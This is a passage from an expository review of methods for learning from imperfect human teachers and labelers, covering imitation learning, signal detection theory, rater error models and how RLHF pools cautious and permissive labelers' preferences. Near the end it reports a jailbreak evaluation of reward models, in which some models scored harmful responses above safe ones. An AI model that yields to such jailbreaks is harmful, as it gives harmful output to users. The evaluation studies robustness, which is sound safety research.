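2. Train the network to guess who took each step, using the current skill levels in the formula.
3. Set each person's skill level to the share of their steps that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If everyone ends up with nearly the same skill level, start again with new random values.

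We can't tell from the names which of the two policies is the good one. Replacing x with 1 − x and every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ leaves the formula's guesses unchanged. Eva at 10% and Finn at 90% fit the data just as well as Eva at 90% and Finn at 10% if the meanings of "good" and "bad" are also swapped. Pan and colleagues settle this by asking an expert to check the labels of five steps. If most of them are wrong, the method swaps all the labels. Checking one step worked about as well as checking five.

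The scores then become rewards for a policy that practices in a simulator. A step with score x receives a reward of −ln(1 − x), so a score of 0.9 gives 2.30 and a score of 0.1 gives 0.11. The network has seen only demonstrations, so it may misjudge the unfamiliar steps the policy takes early in training. The method therefore keeps training the network, using the policy's own steps as examples of bad behavior and regularly reselecting the highest-scoring demonstrated steps as examples of good behavior. It stops reselecting once the selection is stable, because by then the policy's steps look much like the good ones.

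Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated walking, running or swimming robots. Each of six simulated demonstrators supplied 5,000 steps, mixing a fully trained policy with an early, clumsy version of it. Their skill levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The table gives average scores. The last column in each group is for an older method, GAIL, trained only on the steps that really were good:

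| Robot | Skill 0.1–0.9: ILEED | LEOS-IL | Good steps only | Skill 0.05–0.15: ILEED | LEOS-IL | Good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 17 | 305 | 294 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL did far better than ILEED, and often nearly as well as a method that had prior information about which steps were good. Part of its advantage over ILEED comes from training its policy in the simulator, which ILEED doesn't do. ILEED's policies also got worse during training. Its best Swimmer policy scored 345, but choosing it required knowing the true scores.

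When the demonstrators' skill levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were almost exactly right. When they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, the estimates were about 0.03 to 0.13 too high, but the demonstrators were still in the right order. On Ant and Walker2d, at most about half of the steps that LEOS-IL first labeled good were actually good. Further training raised that share to 98% on Ant and 92% on Walker2d.

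The method needs outside knowledge beyond five answers from an expert. Pan and colleagues told it what share of all steps to select as good, using the true average. In the low-skill test on Ant, selecting 20% instead of the correct 10% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757. They kept another setting, the share of good steps the method expects when it calculates scores, at 0.5 throughout. At 0.4, the method labeled every step in the low-skill Ant test as bad, and at 0.6 it mislabeled about 80% of them.

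The simulated demonstrators also fit the method's assumptions exactly, because they all mixed the same two policies. Real people make their own kinds of mistakes, and some do a task differently but equally well. The two-policy model can't represent more than one good way of doing a task.

### Explicit rules for racing

A team that can specify good behavior doesn't need to infer it from which teacher took which action. In *MEGA-DAgger*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a racing policy on takeovers from several imperfect experts, who took turns supervising it. The researchers judged the experts' actions with measures of safety and speed.

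Their method first removes dangerous corrections. It calculates a margin, h, which is the squared distance to the nearest obstacle minus the square of a minimum safe distance. The safety score at step t is

h at step t + 1 − (1 − γ) × h at step t

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, a car may lose up to a fifth of its margin in one step. If the margin falls from 1 to 0.85, the score is 0.05 and the data stay. If it falls to 0.7, the score is −0.1, and the method ends the run and discards the previous 70 steps as well, since the mistake probably began earlier.

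It then looks for conflicts, where experts act differently in similar situations. For each action, it rescales the safety score and the car's speed to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them. The action with the highest total replaces the others in the data. Suppose a careful driver gets 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for speed, while an aggressive one gets 0.5 and 0.8. The aggressive driver wins by 1.3 to 1.2. If safety counted double, the careful driver would win by 2.1 to 1.8. Sun and colleagues weighted the two measures equally but noted that designers could set the weights to suit their preferences.

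The method was tested with five simulated experts who tried to overtake another car. All five used the same racing strategy, but each had a 50% chance of steering the wrong way at unpredictable moments. The experts collided in 29% to 40% of runs and overtook in 59% to 71%. The learned policy collided in 21% and overtook in 78%. It could beat every expert because the experts tended to crash in different parts of the track, so where one did badly, another usually had a better action.

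On average, the policy did about 15% better than one trained with HG-DAgger and the same safety filter. But the HG-DAgger policy learned from only one expert, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of settling conflicts between experts from the benefit of having five of them. The five experts also differed only in their errors. Sun and colleagues mention aggressive and conservative drivers as a reason for their work, but they didn't test the method on any.

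A safety rule doesn't always reduce speed much. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated racing expert broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 runs, with a lap time of 5.171 seconds. A filter that replaced unsafe actions with nearby safe ones removed every violation and raised the lap time by about 1%, to 5.219 seconds.

### Adjusting the actions without rating the people

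Counter-BC, the method in Sagheb and Losey's *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assumes that people try to show a simple policy and that errors make their actions look more complicated than they meant. It therefore treats each recorded action as a rough indication of what the person intended, and lets the policy choose any action within a distance Δ of it. It does not try to work out which people are reliable.

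For each recorded step, the computer samples some candidate actions within that distance. If p is the probability that the policy gives to a candidate, and q is the same probability rescaled so that the candidates add up to 1, the loss is the sum of

−q ln p

over the candidates. Suppose there are two candidates. A policy that gives each of them a probability of 45% has a loss of 0.80. One that gives 90% to a single candidate and almost nothing to the other has a loss of about 0.11, whichever candidate it picks. One that gives each only 5%, and prefers something outside the permitted range, has a loss of 3.00. Training therefore favors a policy that commits to one action near what the person did. Because neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar situations, the result is usually a smoother policy than the one in the data.

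When Δ is 0, this is ordinary cloning. If Δ is too large, the policy ignores the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey recommend values from 0.2 to 0.5 when the largest possible action has size 1, with higher values for novices. Designers therefore still judge skill, but they make a single judgment for all the teachers.

In Sagheb and Losey's main experiment, 20 people each controlled a robot arm with a joystick for two minutes to hit an air hockey puck. The researchers merged the recordings, trained policies on samples of different sizes and ran 50 tests of each method. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than plain behavior cloning and two other methods. One of those two was a simplified ILEED that had no information about who had supplied each action. Sagheb and Losey acknowledge that this may have hurt its performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether adjusting actions works better than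 rating people.

Counter-BC also assumes that all the teachers want the same thing. Suppose one driver passes a parked van at a speed of 0.9 and another at 0.3. With Δ at 0.4, the first driver's permitted range is 0.5 and above, and the second's is 0.7 and below. A policy that always drives at 0.6 satisfies both, although neither driver chose that speed. Counter-BC doesn't count caution as a fault in the driver, but it still treats the difference between the drivers as error.

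### When caution looks like unreliability

Rating teachers' reliability can remove a cautious teacher's influence altogether. Suppose five equally skilled drivers approach parked vans that might hide a child. Four always keep their speed, and one always slows down. If each driver supplies the same amount of data, a policy cloned from all of it slows down 20% of the time.

ILEED can explain the record in two ways, and it prefers the one with the higher average log-likelihood:

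- All five drivers are reliable, and the good policy slows down 20% of the time. The average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- The good policy never slows down, and the cautious driver chooses at random near vans. The average is 0.2 ln 0.5 = −0.14.

The second explanation fits the data much better, so the policy learns never to slow down. This happens because the method assumes there is one good policy, and that policy fits the data best if it matches the majority. The result is not evidence that slowing down is a mistake.

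Giving each person a single reliability weight for all situations partly protects a cautious driver. Suppose five drivers make the same choices except near vans, where only one slows down. If the method rates that driver as unreliable, it also underestimates how likely their ordinary driving was. This is enough to stop the method from discounting the driver as long as vans account for less than 20% of the record, and the policy still slows down near vans 20% of the time. If vans account for more than 20%, the policy never slows down. A cautious driver therefore keeps some influence only if their caution is limited to rare situations.

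The record contains evidence that the driver isn't choosing at random. A random driver would slow down for about half of the vans and would have about a one in a million chance of slowing down for 20 in a row. ILEED can't use this evidence because it models every departure from the good policy as random choice. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that a single measure of expertise is simple and suggest that later models could include other kinds of fault.

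LEOS-IL can detect a consistent pattern, but it has only two categories. Slowing down near vans would probably go into one and carrying on into the other. The expert's answers would determine which category counts as good, regardless of how many drivers are in each. A permissive expert could cause the careful driver's habit to be treated as an error, and a cautious expert could do the same to the other four drivers' habit. The expert might not even know this was happening, because the answers apply to the whole record, so five questions about parking could also determine what the policy does near vans.

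Weighting teachers by skill can change how cautious the policy is, even when the skill estimates are accurate. In the tunnel study, novices intervened earlier than experienced users and gave worse corrections. Giving novices less weight would therefore also reduce the influence of many early interventions, and the resulting policy would wait longer. Engineers might want that, since the experienced users knew the robot often recovered by itself, but they couldn't tell from the reliability scores that they had made this choice.

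Engineers can check for this by comparing a low-rated person's actions with the learned policy. Random errors should fall on both sides, with some actions too fast and others too slow. If nearly all the differences are toward slowing down or leaving more room, the person probably has a stricter standard or a systematic bias, and a model with separate parameters for strictness and skill would describe them better.

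## Separating a labeler's strictness from error

Psychologists have used signal detection theory since the 1950s to measure strictness and skill separately. The theory applies when someone has to sort cases into two kinds based on uncertain evidence, such as when a labeler watches a clip and decides whether the driving in it is unsafe. Labelers are a simpler case than overseers because a labeler can't change what happens next in the clip.

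### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each clip gives the labeler a stronger or weaker impression of danger. Unsafe clips give stronger impressions on average, but some safe clips look alarming and some unsafe ones look harmless. The labeler flags a clip when the impression exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the labeler tells safe clips from unsafe ones. It depends on the gap between the average impressions of the two kinds, relative to how much impressions vary within each kind.

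Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for both. They need only the hit rate H, which is the share of unsafe clips that the labeler flags, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of safe clips that the labeler flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(5%) is −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the two average impressions. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between them. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means the labeler flags readily. Psychologists call a low criterion "liberal" because the person says yes easily, but when yes means "unsafe", a labeler with a low criterion is cautious.

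Here are three labelers with different rates:

| Labeler | Unsafe clips flagged | Safe clips flagged | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the clips are unsafe | Accuracy if one in ten is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| B | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | +0.56 | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

A and B are equally good at telling safe clips from unsafe ones, but they use different thresholds. C has a neutral threshold and is much worse at telling them apart. If half the clips are unsafe, A and B have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal their different thresholds. But most real driving is safe. When only one clip in ten is unsafe, A's accuracy falls almost to C's level, and an engineer who removed the least accurate labelers would treat A's caution much like C's errors. ILEED can make a similar mistake because it gives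 each labeler a single reliability weight.

A company can move a labeler's criterion by changing the instructions, but improving poor sensitivity requires training or clearer footage. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. They also report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved.

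The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment likewise refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The refusal rate for dangerous commands is a hit rate, which alone can't show whether the testers had become more permissive or less able to spot danger. If they also refused fewer harmless commands, their criterion had probably moved. If they refused harmless commands as often as before, their sensitivity had fallen.

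The conclusion that A and B are equally sensitive depends on the assumption that impressions of safe and unsafe clips follow bell curves of the same width. If impressions of unsafe clips were spread 1.25 times as widely, the same rates would put the average impressions of safe and unsafe clips 2.58 apart for A and 2.30 apart for B, in units of the spread for safe clips, so A would be more sensitive. This assumption can be tested with graded answers, though not with yes-or-no answers. Labelers who rate danger on a four-point scale each supply three pairs of rates, one for each place where the line between safe and unsafe could go.

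### An error table for each labeler

Calculating H and F requires knowing which clips were really unsafe. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate individual error rates without that knowledge. The paper addressed errors in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in full. Each item i belongs to a true class that nobody observes, and πₖ is the share of all items in class k. Each labeler j has an error table. Its entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the labeler answers l when the true class is k. If yᵢⱼ is labeler j's answer for item i, the probability of all the answers together is

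∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

For each class an item could belong to, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the answers the item received. With two classes, a labeler's table consists of H, F and their complements, so d′ and c can be calculated directly from it.

The difficulty is that good tables require the true classes, and good guesses about the classes require the tables. The solution is to alternate between them, as in *DAiSEE*, a collection of video snippets labeled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration. *DAiSEE* (2016) describes the procedure in these steps:

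1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from everyone's answers.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each labeler's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results meet a stopping rule.

Dawid and Skene used a probabilistic version, which they called "slow but sure". A clip that is 70% likely to be unsafe counts as 0.7 of an unsafe clip and 0.3 of a safe one in every labeler's table.

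The tables show that the same answer can be stronger evidence from one labeler than from the other. B flags unsafe clips 14 times as often as safe ones, compared with only about three times for A, so a flag from B is strong evidence of danger and a flag from A is weaker. But A leaves 70% of safe clips unflagged and only 5% of unsafe ones, so A's failure to flag a clip is strong evidence of safety, while B's is weak. A method that treated every unflagged clip as equally approved would lose this distinction.

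If A and C flag a clip and B doesn't, the clip is unsafe by majority vote. In the model, A's flag and B's non-flag cancel out exactly, so only C's flag affects the estimate. The clip is then 70% likely to be unsafe if half of all clips are unsafe, but only 21% likely if one in ten is.

Pullin and colleagues point out that the alternating method often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 when samples are small. A labeler who happened to flag every likely unsafe clip would get a miss rate of 0, and the method would then treat any clip this person left unflagged as certainly safe, whatever the other labelers said. Their software avoids this by starting with a weak prior for each labeler, equivalent to about eight imaginary answers per class, 60% of them correct. For someone who flagged all of ten clips known to be unsafe, this gives a hit rate of (10 + 4.8)/(10 + 8), or 82%, instead of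 100%.

The same starting belief also determines which class is "safe" and which is "unsafe", because the data alone would fit equally well with the two classes swapped throughout. Another version of the model assumes that labelers resemble one another and pulls each labeler's table toward the group's average. This generally improves predictions, but it makes a cautious newcomer with few labels look more typical than they are.

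### When labelers make the same mistakes

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the model's main assumption is that labelers answer independently of one another once the true class is fixed. Under this assumption, two people who both miss an unsafe clip do so by coincidence, but in practice both may miss it because the pedestrian was hard to see. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter argue in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) that the model therefore fails to reproduce important patterns in real ratings, and they add a difficulty parameter for each item.

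Differences in strictness break the assumption too. Suppose five labelers make no perceptual errors and judge equal numbers of clips at each danger level from 0 to 6. One flags everything from level 2 up, and the other four flag only level 6. The Dawid–Skene model can fit these answers perfectly by treating only level 6 as unsafe. The four permissive labelers are then never wrong, while the cautious labeler has a hit rate of 100% but a false-alarm rate of 67%, because it flags four of the six levels classed as safe.

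The table is still more informative than a single reliability score, because it shows that all of the cautious labeler's supposed errors are in one direction. But the labels the model produces for training would follow the four permissive labelers.

Repeated answers from one source can create false confidence. *BayesPath* (2026) estimates an error table for an AI system that reads pathology slides. The system labels each slide several times, from different views, and a mistake in one view is likely to recur in others. The method therefore raises the probability of each vote to the power 1/n, where n is the number of votes on the slide, so all the votes together count as one observation.

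The effect can be large. Suppose a system gives the right answer 80% of the time, and eight of its ten votes favor the first of two equally likely diagnoses. If the votes were independent, the odds for that diagnosis would be 4⁶ to 1, or more than 4,000 to 1. With the correction, they are 4^0.6 to 1, or about 2.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 70%. A company could apply similar caution to ten labelers trained by the same supervisor.

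### A threshold and a noise level for each labeler

The trouble in the example of the five labelers comes from forcing every clip into one of two classes. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, give each item a position x on a continuous scale instead. Labeler j sees x plus random noise with a standard deviation of σⱼ, and flags the item if the result reaches a threshold τⱼ. The probability of a flag is

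Φ((x − τⱼ) / σⱼ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in MILE. Changing the threshold moves the point at which the labeler becomes likely to flag. Adding noise makes the change from rarely flagging to usually flagging more gradual. This table shows the chance of a flag for three labelers:

| Labeler | Clearly safe clip (x = −1.5) | Borderline clip (x = 0) | Clearly unsafe clip (x = 1.5) |
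|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (τ = −0.5, σ = 0.5) | 2% | 84% | 100% |
| Permissive (τ = 0.5, σ = 0.5) | 0% | 16% | 98% |
| Careless (τ = 0, σ = 2) | 23% | 50% | 77% |

The cautious and permissive labelers agree on clear cases and disagree on borderline ones. The careless labeler also makes mistakes on clear cases. This difference makes it possible to separate strictness from error if the labelers see enough clear and borderline clips.

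The positions, thresholds and noise levels are all unknown, so Welinder and colleagues adjust the labelers' parameters while holding the items' positions fixed, then do the reverse. They usually reach a stable answer within 20 rounds. To simplify the calculation, they divide the threshold and the other labeler parameters by the noise before fitting them. In the five-labeler example, such a model can place the clips that only the cautious person flags between those nobody flags and those everybody flags, and can describe all five labelers as accurate people with different thresholds.

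They tested the model on workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the most direct test, the workers looked at 180 blurred ellipses, tilted at different angles, and picked those that were more vertical than horizontal. Twenty workers labeled each image. The researchers knew the angles, so they could calculate each worker's true sensitivity and criterion and compare them with the model's estimates, which used only the labels. The estimates were accurate, and the workers varied in both sensitivity and criterion.

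Judgments often depend on more than one feature, so the full model can give each item several coordinates and each labeler a weight for each coordinate. In one experiment, the researchers told some workers to sort invented creatures by height and others to sort them by color. The model recovered the two groups without being given the workers' instructions. It also detected a few people who gave reversed answers because they had misread an unclear instruction, and flipped those answers back.

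In another experiment, 40 workers looked for ducks in each of 240 photographs, which showed ducks, geese, grebes or no clear bird. Some workers separated ducks from everything else, some counted grebes as ducks, and some counted both grebes and geese. The model's labels were correct 75.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for majority voting. GLAD, a method that models labelers' competence and the difficulty of images but not labelers' thresholds, scored 60.4%. In simulations, GLAD also did worse than majority voting when thresholds varied widely.

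The duck experiment had a right answer, since a grebe is not a duck, but labelers who disagree about driving may each have a defensible idea of danger. A model with several coordinates could reveal such a disagreement, and engineers would then know not to apply LfDI's comparison rule. Someone would still have to choose which idea of danger the policy should learn.

It also doesn't settle where to draw the line between safe and unsafe when everyone agrees about what danger is. Welinder and colleagues assume that the two classes are centered at −1 and +1, and this assumption determines which items the model classifies as unsafe. An engineer could keep the items' estimated positions and choose a different line, such as the threshold of the most cautious reliable labeler.

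### Radiologists who diagnosed more and missed more

Doctors face the same problem with higher stakes. Stanislaw and Todorov report that in a 1949 address, a leading radiologist noted that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that this was partly because radiologists used different criteria. Radiologists were later told to examine all images with a low criterion first, then re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

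David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022) studied how much of the variation in radiologists' decisions comes from skill rather than strictness. They analyzed more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Usually only one radiologist read each scan, so they couldn't compare several people's readings of the same case, as Dawid and Skene did. They relied on near-random assignment, which gives different radiologists similar mixes of patients.

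Let S be the share of patients who really have pneumonia, which random assignment makes about the same for every radiologist. Let P be the share that a given radiologist diagnoses, and M the share whose pneumonia the radiologist misses. Missed cases tend to come to light when patients return still ill. The two rates are then

H = (S − M) / S

F = (P − S + M) / (1 − S)

For example, two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 194 patients and misses 4 cases. The second diagnoses it in 462 and misses 10. The first has a hit rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of about 11%, and the second has rates of 90% and about 41%. Their sensitivities (d′) are about 3 and 1.5.

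If the two radiologists differed only in how willing they were to diagnose, the one who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases. But the second radiologist diagnoses more and also misses more, so the second must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. This holds for any value of S that they share, because the second always has the lower hit rate and the higher false-alarm rate.

A less skilled doctor has a good reason to diagnose more. In the example, both radiologists consider a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With nine healthy patients for every sick one, the best rule is then to diagnose whenever the evidence is at least 9/20, or 0.45, times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. With bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is

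c = ln(0.45) / d′

or about −0.27 for the first radiologist and −0.53 for the second. The second has to diagnose many more healthy people to avoid missing sick ones. The two have different criteria even though they agree about the costs, so c measures where a person draws the line but not necessarily how much they care about safety. The same reasoning may apply to the novices in the tunnel study, who knew less about the robot and stepped in earlier.

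Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Many people had attributed differences between doctors to their preferences, and a rule based on that view might require everyone to diagnose at the same rate. In the example, if the second radiologist diagnosed only 194 patients, as the first does, missed cases would rise from 10 to about 33. A robotics company that told its novices to intervene as rarely as its experts could get a similar result.

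### What the data need to contain

Separating strictness from skill requires extra information, which the studies above got in different ways. One source is overlap, where several people judge the same items. Two labelers are not enough for the Dawid–Skene model without further assumptions. Their yes-or-no answers can form four patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so the data give only three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the share of unsafe items and two error rates for each labeler. With three labelers, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, and the model can usually be solved if the labelers' errors are independent and their answers are better than chance.

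Random assignment can replace overlap only if later events reveal some of the mistakes. Otherwise, it shows only how often each person flags items. When half the clips in a batch are unsafe, C flags 50% of the batch, and so would a much more skilled labeler with a neutral criterion.

The most direct way to separate strictness from error is to mix in clips that the company has already classified and count each labeler's hits and false alarms. With 50 safe and 50 unsafe clips, the standard errors for A would be about 0.35 for sensitivity and 0.18 for the criterion. These are small enough to tell A's criterion from B's with confidence, and A's sensitivity from C's fairly well. However, Han and colleagues warn that supposedly correct labels are "often biased and almost always noisy". If the person who classified the clips called borderline ones safe, a cautious labeler's flags on them would count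 as false alarms.

Records of interventions rarely contain any of these. Usually only one overseer watches a run, assigned by shift and route. A takeover also hides whether the system would have recovered by itself, so justified and unnecessary takeovers look the same.

Failures without a takeover do appear in the record, much like the radiologists' missed cases. A fleet that assigned overseers to runs at random could therefore use the same two formulas, with S as the share of runs that would fail without intervention. If 1% of runs would fail and an overseer catches 95% of those, the overseer misses one failure in every 2,000 runs, so collecting even 25 misses would take 50,000 runs per overseer. Waiting for that many failures would be unacceptable on public roads.

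An experiment could get the information more safely. The tunnel study had the necessary overlap, but every tunnel contained a failure, so researchers couldn't measure false alarms. Adding tunnels in which the robot slowed down and then recovered would let them measure false alarms too. A company could do the same with recordings by asking overseers to mark when they would take over, though people may react differently when nothing is at stake.

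Even then, an overseer's strictness may change from one run to the next. If A's criterion varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, A's measured sensitivity would fall from 2.17 to about 1.53, even though A could still see danger just as well. The estimates would count some of the variation in A's strictness as error. To separate the two, researchers could record what A had been told, how long A had been working and what else A was doing.

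## Preference and safety labels for language models

Companies also train chatbots on labelers' judgments, but they usually ask labelers which of two answers is better, not whether a single answer is unsafe. When a user asks for something risky, one answer may be a refusal. A cautious labeler prefers the refusal for some requests that a permissive labeler would want answered. Each labeler therefore has a threshold, as overseers do, and the trained model learns one too.

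### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A labeler compares two answers to the same request and picks one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as the cost function in LfDI, so the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a labeler prefers the first. Engineers then train the language model to write answers with high scores while keeping it close to its original version.

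The reward model's input includes the request and the answer, but not who did the labeling. Suppose 100 labelers compare an answer to a borderline request with a refusal. Sixty slightly prefer the answer, with a strength of 1, and forty strongly prefer the refusal, with a strength of 10. If everyone always picks their favorite, the answer wins 60% of the comparisons. The loss is lowest when the model's probability is also 60%, which gives

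r(answer) − r(refusal) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

so the model favors the answer. The average strength of preference is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

which favors the refusal by 3.4. If the forty cared ten times as much again, the average would fall to −39.4, but the scores would stay the same, because a comparison records only which answer won.

People disagree about whether the average means anything. It counts one person's 10 ten times as much as another person's 1, but nobody can measure two people's feelings on a common scale. If every labeler's preference counted as 1, the answer would win by 0.2. Defenders of the average can reply that counting preferences equally is also a judgment about their strength, since it gives someone who fears serious harm no more weight than someone who finds refusals mildly annoying.

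The result also depends on how people choose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that people with weak preferences often pick the option they like less. If each labeler follows their own Bradley–Terry model, a labeler with a preference of strength 1 picks the answer 73% of the time, and one with a preference of strength 10 almost always picks the refusal. The answer then wins only about 44% of the comparisons and the pooled difference in scores is −0.25, so the hundred labelers, with the same preferences, would now produce a model that refuses.

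### How pooled training ranks several answers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks three or more answers by their Borda count if the labeler's identity is hidden and the data cover every pair of answers equally. The Borda count is an old voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

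The count depends on which other answers are available. Suppose engineers add a refusal that lectures the user. All 100 labelers prefer the polite refusal to the lecture, but the forty cautious ones still prefer the lecture to the answer:

| Response | Wins against the answer | Wins against the polite refusal | Wins against the lecture | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
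| Polite refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Lecture | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The polite refusal now scores highest, about 0.3 above the answer, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% still prefer the answer. The engineers who choose the candidates therefore affect how cautious the model becomes, perhaps without knowing it.

Labelers could also change the result by lying. If the sixty permissive labelers claimed to prefer the lecture to the polite refusal, the polite refusal's count would fall to 40% and the answer would come first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can reward this kind of misreporting.

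They also identified conditions under which pooling does no damage. If differences between labelers add the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, the scores rank answers in the same order as average strength. Labelers with different thresholds are unlikely to meet this condition, since they disagree more about risky answers than about harmless ones. They also proved that when people always pick the answer they prefer, no method can reliably recover the order of average strengths from comparisons alone.

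Gölz and colleagues measured how much this can cost. They put each person's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and let β describe how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers. If each labeler makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

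For β = 5, the limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the benefit they could have had. When β is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice this limit. RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β if the model has to stay close to its original version.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. With only two options, however, it picks the one that wins most of the comparisons.

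### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the reward model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that a labeler prefers a to b is then

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. An answer that divides labelers should get a wide range, and collecting more data would not make it narrower.

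Engineers can avoid divisive answers by ranking each answer on a point near the bottom of its range, such as the score that 99% of the range lies above. For a bell curve, this point is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose an answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The answer has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks higher because its low point is −0.7, compared with −3.7 for the answer.

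The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. Their training data came from Anthropic. Labelers had judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. The merged data didn't show which instruction applied. For each jailbreak, the researchers checked whether the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. They also checked how often it agreed with labelers about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful:

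| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by low point | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
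| List of scores, ranked by low point | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one when ranked by their mean scores, so the improvement came from using the low point of each score range. The ranges could also help reveal that training data mixed different goals. In the version with a mean and spread, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness data, 77% with only harmlessness data, and 53% with both. A company could notice such a drop even if it had never recorded its instructions.

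The hidden difference between labelers in this experiment was which of two sets of instructions they followed, as with Tesla's test drivers, not how cautious or permissive they were. Ranking responses by a low point in their range of scores doesn't always favor caution, because it penalizes any response that divides labelers, including a refusal. For example, if some labelers thought it dangerous to refuse advice about an overdose, the refusal would get a wide range of scores and a low rank. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks and ordinary requests, which doesn't show how a finished chatbot would treat harmless requests that sound dangerous.

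### Choosing whom to ask

A learner can also choose which person should make the next comparison. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give each teacher a rationality β, which works like the β above but differs from person to person. A teacher prefers item i to item j with probability

e^(βR(i)) / (e^(βR(i)) + e^(βR(j)))

where R is the true reward. The learner repeats three steps:

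1. It draws two items at random.
2. For each teacher, it calculates how accurate its estimate of R would be, on average, after that teacher's reply.
3. It asks the teacher with the best expected result and updates its estimate.

A less rational teacher is often the best one to ask. Suppose the learner already knows that i is better than j, but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 1. A teacher with β = 10 would choose i more than 99% of the time in either case, so its reply would reveal almost nothing about the gap. A teacher with β = 1 would choose i 62% of the time if the gap were 0.5 and 73% if it were 1, so several replies would help distinguish the two. The frequency of mistakes reveals how strong a preference is, which is also why noisy choices reversed the result in the hundred-labeler example.

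Barnett and colleagues tested the method on restaurant recommendations, with 21 simulated teachers whose rationality, β, ranged from 0 to 4. It learned more accurately than methods that always queried the most rational teacher or picked one at random. It tended to select highly rational teachers first, to learn which features were good or bad, and less rational ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

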